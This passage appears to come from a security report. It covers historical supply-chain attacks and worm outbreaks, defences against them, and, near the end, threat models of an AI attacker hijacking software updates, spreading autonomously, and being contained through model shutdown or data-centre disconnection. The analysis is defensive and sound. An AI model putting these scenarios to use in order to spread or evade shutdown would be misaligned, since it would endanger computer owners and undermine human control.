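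CCleaner is a tool that deletes unneeded files. Attackers broke into the network of its maker, Piriform, and hid malware in a version released with the company's genuine digital signature. The antivirus firm Avast, which had just bought Piriform, later found that 1.65 million computers had contacted the attackers' server. The attackers sent further malware to only 40 of them, at technology and telecommunications companies. Most CCleaner users never received the infected version, because it was for 32-bit Windows and the free edition didn't update itself.

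Intruders infected an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders used their access at fewer than 1% of the organisations that had installed the infected update.

In both cases the attackers were spying on chosen targets, so the small number of computers they singled out is little evidence that anything prevented a wider attack. The attackers who compromised CCleaner could have sent destructive malware to more than a million computers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a defence would have stopped them.

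On 27 June 2017, attackers released NotPetya through hijacked updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The malware made computers' data unrecoverable. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. Within a company, NotPetya spread by itself, using stolen passwords and the flaw that WannaCry had exploited, so one office with M.E.Doc could expose a multinational's whole network. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

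Microsoft initially counted fewer than 20,000 machines infected with NotPetya worldwide, which must have been far too low if Maersk alone had to reinstall 49,000. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion. NotPetya spread through the networks its victims were connected to and did not probe the Internet at random, so most of the companies it damaged had business in Ukraine.

XZ is a small compression tool included in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its volunteer maintainer, became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in. Test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems already included it when Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in took half a second longer than it should. Freund published the discovery on 29 March, weeks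 before new releases of Fedora and Ubuntu were due. Luck played a large part, because no existing check would have caught the backdoor.

### Worms that spread through packages

Programmers build much of their software out of *packages*, reusable code that other people wrote. npm, which GitHub owns, is the largest public collection of JavaScript packages. A program may use hundreds of packages, many of them only because other packages depend on them, and may fetch new versions automatically.

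The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spreads through these packages. When a developer's computer or a *build server* (a machine that assembles programs automatically) installs an infected package, the worm steals the passwords and access keys it finds there. If any of them can be used to publish packages, the worm publishes infected versions of those packages too. *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages* (Pandya, van der Zee and Brown, 2025) reported that the first wave had reached nearly 500 packages, including some that belonged to CrowdStrike.

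A second version, in November 2025, is the only one with a good count of infected machines, because the worm put its stolen data in public GitHub repositories that researchers could study. *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, from the cloud security firm Wiz, counts more than 12,000 different machines, which Wiz considers almost all the victims. Witty infected about as many, but these machines belonged to important organisations, including over a third of the 100 largest American companies. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* identifies 1,195 affected organisations.

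Few of the victims were ordinary computer users. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), 23% of the infections were on developers' machines, and most of the others were on build servers. Two packages caused more than 60% of all infections.

The stolen keys could be used to attack other update channels, including those of programs whose users may never have heard of npm. In December, thieves took $7 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency program, by releasing a malicious version of its browser extension. Wiz found that Shai-Hulud had earlier stolen keys that could be used to publish that extension, and Trust Wallet said it had "high confidence" that the two incidents were probably related.

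More waves followed in 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, documented 373 infected versions of 169 packages on 11 May. The worm's source code became public the next day, and copycats soon appeared. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that later that month, attackers published 639 infected versions in an hour through one maintainer's account.

### ChainDrop: 400 packages or 1,300

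ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a package for storing data, after the attacker took over the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 430 affected packages, while the headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave three times as many.

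The larger figure is a count of versions, not packages. One package can have dozens of versions, and the worm published infected copies of many old ones. TechRadar's own text quotes the security firm Aikido's count of 868 packages across 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also describes the 1,300 as versions. The same confusion probably explains why VPN Central's *Mini Shai-Hulud attack hits @antv npm packages* reported the removal of 640 malicious packages in the May wave, one more than Woollacott's count of versions.

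That leaves several different counts for ChainDrop:

| Source | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Likhith, of StepSecurity | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, in TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 |
| HOL | 434 | 1,381 |
| SafeDep's confirmed count, in The Hacker News | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep's wider count, in The Hacker News | 353 | 442 |

The best-supported figure is a little over 400 packages. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists 434, and Microsoft and Unit 42 also counted more than 400. Aikido's figure of 868 is exactly twice HOL's, although both report the same number of versions. Every package may have been counted twice, but nobody has confirmed this. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) cautions that outsiders could not reproduce the wider totals from a complete public list.

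*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) also lists the 444 packages by owner. Four groups make up 335 of them, because one stolen key can give access to everything its owner publishes. There were therefore far fewer separate break-ins than packages.

### How long the infected versions were available

The infected version of keyv came out at 09:35 UTC. A public warning appeared at 10:17, and npm went back to a clean version at about 11:15, an hour and 40 minutes after the infected release. One of the other early packages was gone after 28 minutes, but Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found that eight of the first 11 infected releases were still npm's default versions at 11:16. Likhith reports that all 11 packages had gone back to safe versions by 18:10. Two packages that the worm infected later were still available then, after more than seven and a half hours.

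Removing a package from npm doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. After the November 2025 outbreak, 100 to 200 new collections of stolen data appeared every day for a month. Wiz traced over 90% of them to an infected add-on for programmers' text editors. The add-on's distributor had withdrawn the infected version and restored an older one, but editors install an update only if its version number is higher, so those with the infected version kept it. On 24 December the developers released a clean version with a higher number. Editors installed it automatically, and within days there were only a handful of new cases.

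### Two billion installs

The packages ChainDrop infected normally have about two billion combined installs a month. That number is a poor guide to how many machines the worm infected, though some coverage used it to describe the size of the attack.

The combined weekly download figure counts many installations several times. Antipov (2026) points out in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* that the same project often uses several of these packages. The three largest have nearly equal weekly totals of 154, 150 and 148 million, which suggests that they are usually downloaded together. Build servers also tend to start afresh for each job, so they download the same packages again.

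Most of those installs were also of clean versions, or happened when no infected version was available. At its usual rate, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in an hour and 40 minutes. Many projects specify a version, so they would have kept getting an older one.

An attack in September 2025 shows how far infected downloads can fall below a package's usual downloads. Attackers tricked the maintainer of debug, chalk and other popular packages into giving up his account, then published infected versions that stayed available for about two hours. Eriksen's *We Got Lucky* gives 2.6 billion usual weekly downloads for these packages and an estimated 2.6 million downloads of the infected versions. The packages would normally have had about 31 million downloads in two hours, so the infected downloads were roughly a twelfth of the usual number. If the same proportion held for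 keyv, a rough guess is 130,000 infected downloads, and the number of infected machines would be lower still.

No one has published a count of the machines ChainDrop infected. Unit 42 saw the worm running in 10 of the environments it monitors and found 453 storage areas with stolen data. Neither number is a total, partly because the worm used public storage only when its main way of sending data failed.

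Still, the debug and chalk attack reached a large share of organisations. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99% of the cloud environments in its data contained at least one of the packages, and that at least 10% contained the malicious code after those two hours. A cloud environment can be an organisation's entire set of rented servers, so this doesn't mean that a tenth of all servers had the code. The code changed the destination of cryptocurrency payments in website visitors' browsers but didn't take over the servers, and the attackers apparently stole very little.

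### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a software maker sends an update to a small share of its customers first and waits to see whether anything goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and noticed the crashes there, about 85,000 machines would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of Falcon in stages, but not the data that caused the outage. It now releases that data in stages too and gives customers more control over when they receive it.

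Releasing an update in stages works well against accidental faults because a crash is obvious. The infected versions of CCleaner and Orion ran normally, so they could have passed through every stage unnoticed. Staging helps against quiet malware only if somebody closely examines the first machines to receive the update.

### Signatures and reproducible builds

A software maker can attach a *digital signature* to an update using a secret key. The customer's machine checks the signature and rejects the update if anyone has altered it since. This stops an attacker from swapping the file on its way to the customer, but it can't show that the file was harmless when the maker signed it. The infected versions of CCleaner and Orion both had valid signatures.

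npm also offers signed *provenance*, a record of where and how a package was built. The first 11 ChainDrop releases had valid provenance because the attacker had used the projects' own release systems. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) explains that such a record is "neither forged nor a safety verdict". But the copies that the worm published with stolen npm keys had no provenance. A rule to reject any new version without it, when earlier versions had it, could therefore have blocked some of the other 433 packages. It would do nothing for packages that never had provenance in the first place.

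With *reproducible builds*, anyone who assembles a program from the same source code gets an identical file, so outsiders can compare the maker's file with their own. The SolarWinds attackers added their code while Orion was being assembled and left the stored source code clean, so an independent build would have differed from the file SolarWinds shipped. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison, though, because Orion's source code isn't public.

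XZ is open source, but its backdoor depended on material that was in the released package and missing from the public source code. Rebuilding from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor, and only comparing the package with the public code would have revealed the difference. That comparison would not have exposed the malware in the first ChainDrop releases, because the attacker had also put it into the public source code.

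### Waiting before installing

Customers can also wait before they install a new version. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that blocks versions newer than a chosen age. A one-day wait would have kept out all 11 of the first ChainDrop releases and the infected versions of debug and chalk. It wouldn't have helped against the four attacks in the earlier table, which went unnoticed for weeks or months.

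ChainDrop could have been discovered even if everybody had waited to install the updates, because researchers didn't need victims to find it. StepSecurity's automatic monitoring flagged the infected releases within minutes, and Snyk's researchers examined the files without installing them. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) claims that scanning and waiting periods kept the infected packages away from its customers, which is plausible, though the company sells that service.

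Since the May attacks, npm has held each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while it scans for malware. In September 2026, four packages containing the same worm as in May still got through. Woollacott quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, who found the packages, as saying that the file was identical to the earlier one. Because the scan missed a known worm, it can't be relied on to catch a new one, and customers still need their own waiting period.

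Waiting to install updates also delays patches, and attackers exploit some flaws within days of the patch. A one-day wait therefore seems a better general rule than a week. Urgent patches could go out sooner if someone independent of the maker has examined them.

### Tighter control over publishing

The package worms need publishing keys that work without a further check. If every release required a person to confirm it with a physical security key, a stolen password or access key would not be enough to publish one. Large projects can also require a second person to approve each release. At 09:08 on the day of the ChainDrop attack, a comment from the maintainer's account warned others not to publish anything until someone had investigated unexpected changes. The infected version of keyv came out 27 minutes later, so a second approver would have had a chance to see the warning.

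Defenders can also cancel keys in bulk. GitHub invalidated 61,274 keys after the May attack, according to VPN Central. Victims are slower to replace keys for other services. A month after the November 2025 outbreak, Wiz found that over 90% of the stolen npm keys no longer worked, but only about half of the stolen cloud keys had been cancelled.

Developers can also stop packages from running their own programs during installation. Wiz found that 99% of the November infections started with such a program. Some packages need to run these programs to work, so developers have to allow exceptions.

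Recovering companies also have to check their own products. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that used infected packages they had published themselves. Returning a rebuilt machine to service could then restart the infection.

### An attacker inside the software maker

No one has published a test of whether an AI system can take over a software maker's releases. But ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages in under four hours with a fixed program and stolen keys, so this kind of attack doesn't need much intelligence. The tested attacker, running on an open-weight model, could probably do something similar. Confirmation by a physical key, a one-day wait and a ban on programs that run during installation should stop most such attacks, because the AI worms tested so far have made no effort to hide.

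If one of the best closed models directs the attack, a software maker's own network is at risk. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in less than a day, and many small companies with popular products probably have weaker protection. Waiting periods help less against an intruder who can quietly change a program from within. Makers would do better to keep the system that signs releases separate from the rest of their network, have an outside party rebuild each release, and watch for intruders, which nobody did in AISI's test.

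The stronger attacker can't forge a signature, but it could take over the system that prepares releases, and the maker would then sign the malware. Independent rebuilding would make this harder, since the attacker would have to put its code where reviewers can see it or break into several organisations at once. AI reviewers as capable as the attacker might find such code, although nobody knows how often. Requiring a person to approve each release with a physical key would prevent a release that no one had approved, but people can approve a change without understanding it.

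Staged release would give defenders the most time, as long as the attacker couldn't alter the schedule. If a software maker with a billion customers released each update to 1% of them on the first day, an attack could reach at most 10 million machines that day, about as many as BadBox 2.0 has infected. Preventing further spread would depend on someone noticing the attack before the update went to more customers.

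The stronger attacker could therefore come closest to infecting the whole world at once through updates. It would still have to take over one of the few largest update systems, or hundreds the size of CrowdStrike's within the same few hours. The largest companies have far more money and staff to protect their releases than Piriform or XZ's volunteers had, but outsiders have little evidence of how well their protections would withstand such an attacker.

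## Emergency response to outbreaks

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded money to unlock them, spread around the world for several hours on 12 May 2017 before a researcher in England stopped it by registering a web address. This triggered a *kill switch*, a condition that makes malware stop when it is met. Defenders can't count on finding a kill switch, and they usually have to filter the malware's traffic, take over the web addresses and servers it reports to, and clean the infected machines, all while it is still spreading.

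### How fast filters have to act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines and measured how many it had infected after 24 hours. They compared address blacklisting filters, which drop all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filters, which drop any message that contains a pattern typical of the worm. They assumed at first that every clean machine used the filter and received every warning.

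A blacklist had to block each infected machine within 20 minutes to keep the worm below 1% of the vulnerable machines. Content filtering could start as late as two hours into the outbreak, because a single pattern blocks every copy of the worm, while a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine.

At 10 random probes a second, an infected machine needed an average of 2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find a victim. That is this worm's epidemic threshold. If infected machines are blocked sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out, just as it would if they were cleaned that quickly.

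Faster worms leave less time to respond. When each infected machine sent 100 probes a second, holding the worm to 10% of the vulnerable machines required a blacklist that reacted within 3 minutes or a content filter that reacted within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even a content filter had to react within 2 minutes. Machines infected with Slammer each sent about 4,000 probes a second early in its outbreak.

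Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody filters. When the customers of three-quarters of the Internet's member networks blocked the worm at the edge of their own networks, it could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest Internet providers worked far better because most traffic passes through them. Filters at the top 20 kept the worm to a minority of machines, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5%.

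Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second could still infect 18% of those machines through the remaining 0.3%, however quickly the filters reacted.

Nobody has built a worldwide system of this kind. It would be harder to build now because most Internet traffic is encrypted, so providers can't search its content for patterns. Moore and colleagues also discussed a milder measure, limiting how quickly each computer contacts machines it hasn't contacted before. If every computer did this, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, but still exponentially.

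### WannaCry, hour by hour

Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months later. The attack code had reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic who wrote under the name MalwareTech, stopped the worm. He described what had happened the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). On the day of the attack, infected machines began looking up an unregistered web address at about 9 a.m. British time. At 10, Hutchins checked a British platform for sharing news of attacks and found nothing unusual. When he returned from lunch at about 2:30, the platform was full of reports from hospitals across the country.

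A fellow researcher gave Hutchins a copy of the malware. He ran it on a test machine, saw it look up an unregistered address, and registered that address. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to count and track infections. He pointed the address to a sinkhole, expecting to learn how far the worm had spread.

Hutchins had already stopped the malware without knowing it. Within seconds of the address going live, an analyst at another company asked him for his copy and then couldn't get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because his sinkhole was close to its maximum load. A large botnet he had redirected there the week before was using much of the bandwidth.

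At 6:23 p.m. Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other addresses. Five minutes later the employee reported that registering the address had made the worm encrypt everybody's files. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter. Hutchins ran the malware twice to test it, once with the address reachable and once without. The malware encrypted his test files only when it could not reach the address.

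WannaCry tried to contact a web address and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins thought its creators had meant this to hide the worm from researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests to any address, and had not considered that somebody might register the address the worm was checking.

The fix worked only on that version of the worm. In *WannaCry*, msuiche (2017) reported registering a second kill-switch address on 14 May, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced another on 15 May. Neither of the versions that used these addresses spread far. Anyone able to change the address could also have removed the kill-switch check, so whoever released these versions probably didn't want a second epidemic.

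Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how other people repeatedly flooded the sinkhole with traffic, first from a Mirai botnet. If the sinkhole had failed during the first 48 hours, the worm would have started spreading again. Some Internet providers and firewall operators also put their own users at risk by blocking the sinkhole's address, presumably because they thought it was part of the attack. The kill switch still protects only machines that can reach it, so an infected network that lost its connection could suffer a new outbreak, as PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage* warned.

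### Infections before and after the kill switch

The usual figure for WannaCry is 200,000 infected computers. Kryptos Logic thought this number came from its own sinkhole. If so, it mostly counts computers that the worm didn't harm. Gary Warner, a computer crime researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, made this objection in Newswise, pointing out that the malware shut down on any machine that reached the sinkhole's address. The sinkhole didn't exist during the hours when the worm did most of its damage.

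The live count also became less accurate as the story spread. According to *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017), it was almost exact at first, but then thousands of people clicked on links to the address out of curiosity, and each visit looked like an infection.

Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch took effect, and that it reached another 2 to 3 million over the next two weeks without harming them. The company also estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in those two weeks, a total that could include the same unpatched computer many times.

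These estimates started from about 727,000 IP addresses and depended on guesses about how many machines shared an address and how often people restarted them. The firm also thought that without the kill switch, the worm could have infected tens of millions of computers. That is possible, since Blaster infected at least 8 million when the Internet was smaller, but owners would also have patched and disconnected machines much faster if they had kept losing their files.

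By December, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million prevented attacks, and the total was growing by at least 100 million a month. The attacks came partly from machines that nobody had cleaned and partly from new machines that companies had set up from old, unpatched copies of Windows. Many owners never noticed the infection because the kill switch had made it harmless.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) recounts Conficker's history and measures how slowly people removed it.

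Every day, infected machines tried 250 new web addresses in search of instructions. The attackers needed to register only one, so defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus firms, academic researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. As with Torpig, researchers could work out each day's addresses ahead of time, so the group registered or blocked them before the machines tried them.

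The group made two mistakes in March, and both times the attackers reached part of the botnet. They updated those machines to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across about a hundred national and other domains and could pass updates directly between machines. In April they used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. Police in several countries arrested members of the $72 million scheme in 2011.

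Early estimates of Conficker's size were fairly close by the standards of the time. Datamation reported one firm's estimate of more than 9 million PCs and another's of about 10 million, and *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) mentioned estimates of 15 million at the peak. The sinkholes recorded 223 million IP addresses in 2009 alone, so Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour instead of the total.

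Their data show that taking the botnet away from its operators did not stop the worm from spreading. In most countries, infections kept growing until around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began its work, and fell only once the worm had few vulnerable machines left to infect. At the peak, the hourly count equaled 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country and more than 1% in the worst.

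After that, Conficker infections in the median country fell by 37% a year, halving about every year and a half. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak began. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than use of the old versions of Windows it could infect, so people with infected computers were replacing them later than other users.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that worked with Internet providers to warn owners of infected computers and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. The comparison included only a handful of such countries, so it could have missed a modest effect. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its operators had lost control of it.

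That was a poor reason to leave the machines alone. About 15% of the IP addresses with infections of GameOver Zeus, a later botnet that stole bank details, also had Conficker infections. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the addresses day by day, a method less likely to confuse different machines that had used the same address.

Countries' levels of software piracy and computing development explained 78% of the variation in their peak infection rates, after adjusting for the versions of Windows people used. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommended giving security updates to everyone, including people who hadn't paid for Windows.

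### Botnets without a central server

Blocking addresses can work on a much larger scale than it did against Conficker. In 2016 police and security firms sinkholed more than 800,000 web addresses used by the Avalanche criminal network, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought down by global operation*. Operators have responded by giving their botnets several ways to receive orders. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes a botnet with four, all of which defenders had to cut at once in May 2026. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that one of them used a blockchain, a public record that no single company can take down.

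Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet whose machines passed commands to one another, and it operated without a central server for most of its existence. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike, American and European authorities and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation cut the botnet off from its operator.

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how defenders could join the network of infected machines and replace the entries on their contact lists with sinkholes. Each machine checked every 40 minutes whether the others on its list were still there, and it accepted any machine that answered correctly. The operator couldn't fix this weakness, because new versions of the virus would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Meanwhile, police in four countries took down the web addresses from which infected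 machines downloaded further malware.

The figures reported for the Sality botnet measure different things. According to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), Europol said the botnet had up to one million machines at its peak and linked it to more than 11 million IP addresses over its lifetime. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, mistook the number of IP addresses for the number of infected devices. The operation to disrupt the botnet cut off just over 15,000 machines.

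By the time defenders stopped Sality, it had shrunk by more than 98% from its peak, no doubt mostly because people had replaced or cleaned their computers. The operation was a technical success, but it took a long time to arrange, as police had been working on the case since 2017.

The malware is still on the machines, and Shadowserver is asking Internet providers to warn the owners. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, notes that nobody has arrested the operator, who could build another botnet. Another operator, Pyotr Levashov, ran three botnets in succession, Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, until his arrest in 2017, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*.

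### Cleaning other people's machines

Defenders who control a botnet can sometimes order its machines to delete the malware. According to TechYes' *Peeling off a botnet's mask* (2011), Microsoft and the antivirus firm Kaspersky took over an earlier version of the Kelihos botnet, which had about 49,000 addresses, in 2011 but decided against deleting the malware because that would have been invasive and illegal. The same year, the FBI removed a botnet called Coreflood from about 19,000 computers, but only after the owners agreed in writing.

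Governments have since become more willing to remove malware from other people's computers. In April 2021 a Texas court let the FBI delete backdoors from hundreds of American e-mail servers without telling their owners first. That month, an update that German police had sent out removed the Emotet malware from computers around the world. In August 2023 the FBI took over the Qakbot botnet, found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and sent out a program that uninstalled the malware. In January 2025 it reported removing a Chinese spying tool, PlugX, from about 4,200 American computers.

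A change to US court rules in December 2016 made such operations easier by letting one judge approve a search of infected computers in many districts. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups objected that a single warrant could let the government into huge numbers of computers owned by victims, not suspects. A faulty clean-up program could also damage the computers it runs on, including those in hospitals. The FBI tested its PlugX command beforehand and found no side effects, but there might be no time for such tests during a fast outbreak. US courts also have no authority over computers in other countries.

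Removing malware doesn't repair the flaw that let it in. The FBI did not patch the e-mail servers in 2021, and both Emotet and Qakbot reappeared in new attacks within months. Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of household devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent it an update that removed the malware. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier study of 2022. The devices remained vulnerable, so the surviving copies kept infecting them.

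Another approach is to disconnect infected computers from the Internet until somebody has cleaned them. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that Internet providers should do this and help with the cleaning. Disconnecting a computer requires no access to it and stops it from infecting others outside the home. But a household that loses its connection may also lose its phone service, and a provider would need a lot of staff to help a million customers at once.

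### Whether defenders could still communicate

Past responses relied on the same Internet the malware used. In 1988 the fix for the Morris worm was sent by e-mail, which some sites had switched off. During the WannaCry outbreak, Hutchins and his colleagues worked through Twitter and online chats, and their sinkhole depended on Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. These services kept running because the worm had infected well under 1% of the world's machines. Malware can also cut its victims off from help, as Conficker did by blocking security companies' websites and switching off Windows updates.

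The best evidence of what happens when a network fails completely comes from accidents. In July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade took down the network of Rogers, a Canadian provider with more than 12 million customers. Its engineers struggled to reach one another because their own phones and Internet connections ran on Rogers.

An outbreak that controlled half of the world's machines would probably also control many of the machines used by companies and response teams. They could prepare by keeping phones from a second provider, some satellite phones, and printed contact lists. These would let them agree on what to do, but not send a patch to a billion computers. To do that, they would first have to restore part of the Internet, using clean machines they had kept disconnected.

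### Malware that needs no instructions

Defenders can seize a botnet's addresses and redirect its machines to a sinkhole, which works because a botnet is of little use to an operator who can't give it orders. An autonomous attacker running on captured machines chooses its own next step, so cutting it off from its creator would not stop it. Even Conficker, a much simpler program, kept spreading for almost two years after defenders had taken control of its addresses. Sality's weakness would also be easy to avoid, because it came from a design that accepted unknown machines and could not change, and malware has a kill switch only if its author leaves one in.

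Some of these methods would still work against the tested attacker. If it uses one of the best closed models, the company that runs the model can shut it off, which works as well as a kill switch if the company notices in time. If it uses an open-weight model, it needs powerful GPUs. Many of these are in the data centres of a few large cloud companies, which could disconnect any that the attacker has captured.

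Blacklisting should also work better against this attacker than it would have against Code Red, because a machine that takes an hour to infect the next one leaves defenders an hour to cut it off, three times as long as in the simulation. But they would have to find nearly every infected machine that quickly, and organisations have typically taken ten days to notice an intruder. Content filters would have trouble, because an AI worm improvises its attacks and may leave no common pattern to search for.

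AI might help close that gap, but no public study seems to have measured how much faster defenders contain an outbreak with it. The AI attack tests of 2026 didn't measure this either, because they had no active defenders. Detection may not be the slowest step, since researchers detected ChainDrop within minutes but some infected packages stayed available for hours. Faster responses would require letting software disconnect machines without human approval, and a mistake by such a system could cause an outage as large as CrowdStrike's.

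The stronger attacker would hide and change its methods, and defenders would have only minutes to find and block each infected machine. They would then have to disconnect whole networks before knowing which machines were infected, and shut down data centres to deprive the attacker of computing power. These shutdowns could save the machines it had not yet reached. The few people who have the authority to order them would have to decide within hours, even though a needless shutdown would do enormous damage.

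## Attackers' mistakes and motives

No attacker is known to have tried to take over most of the world's machines. The attackers behind Code Red, Slammer and Blaster let their worms spread freely but made mistakes, and many of the more skilled attackers since then have deliberately used only a few of the machines they could reach. The size of past outbreaks therefore depended partly on what the attackers wanted and how carefully they worked, which defenders don't control.

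### What attackers wanted

Many early worm authors seem to have had no serious aim. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, concluded that worm authors at the time were "in it for kicks" or perhaps testing. He expected criminals and armed forces to write the next generation, because infected machines had become valuable. Spammers were paying 3 to 10 cents a week to send mail through each infected machine, so a botnet of a million could have earned $30,000 to $100,000 a week.

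Criminals who rent out infected machines need them to keep working, and they don't want an outbreak large enough to attract the police and prompt everybody to patch. Conficker's operators infected millions of machines and used them mainly to sell fake antivirus software.

The need for profit also protects many potential victims. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, most Internet users escape harm each year because an attack on millions of people has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than the information is worth. Suppose an attack costs $1 per person and earns $500 from one person in a thousand. The attacker loses an average of 50 cents per person. If AI cut the cost to 10 cents, the attacker would make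 an average of 40 cents per person.

Spies need secrecy, and every extra infection makes discovery more likely. The attackers who compromised CCleaner, for example, used only 40 of the computers they had infected.

Governments also fear that their own cyberattacks could hurt them. The New York Times' *Halted '03 Iraq plan illustrates U.S. fear of cyberwar risk* (2009) describes an American plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts with a cyberattack before the invasion of Iraq. Officials worried that the effects would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps the United States. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues that a Chinese attack on the American power grid would hurt China too, because the two economies depend on each other.

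Attackers also worry about retaliation. Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that President Obama worried other countries could use American cyberattacks to justify their own, and that no country depended on computers more than the United States. A former intelligence official told Sanger, "We've considered a lot more attacks than we have gone ahead with."

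These fears don't restrain every government. In a column in BusinessDay, Nye wrote that economic ties probably have little effect on North Korea, which has few of them. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry. Russia has much closer ties to the world economy, but NotPetya still spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers tried to limit its spread and its damage. According to unnamed officials cited by Sanger, the United States and Israel built the worm to destroy the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. They wanted to use it repeatedly, so it had to stay secret. When centrifuges began to fail in 2008, the attackers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

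Stuxnet looked for particular Siemens industrial controllers and did physical damage only where it found the equipment it was built for. The security firm Symantec's February 2011 *Stuxnet Dossier* reports that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Over networks, the worm spread only locally and did not search the whole Internet. Its makers had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

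Even so, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines by 29 September 2010, about 40% of them outside Iran. It found infected addresses in more than 155 countries. The true number of infected machines was probably higher, because Symantec could count only those that reached the attackers' servers.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the machines it had passed through. Using the records in 3,280 samples, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Those ten led to an average of 1,200 infections each, despite the limits on the worm's spread.

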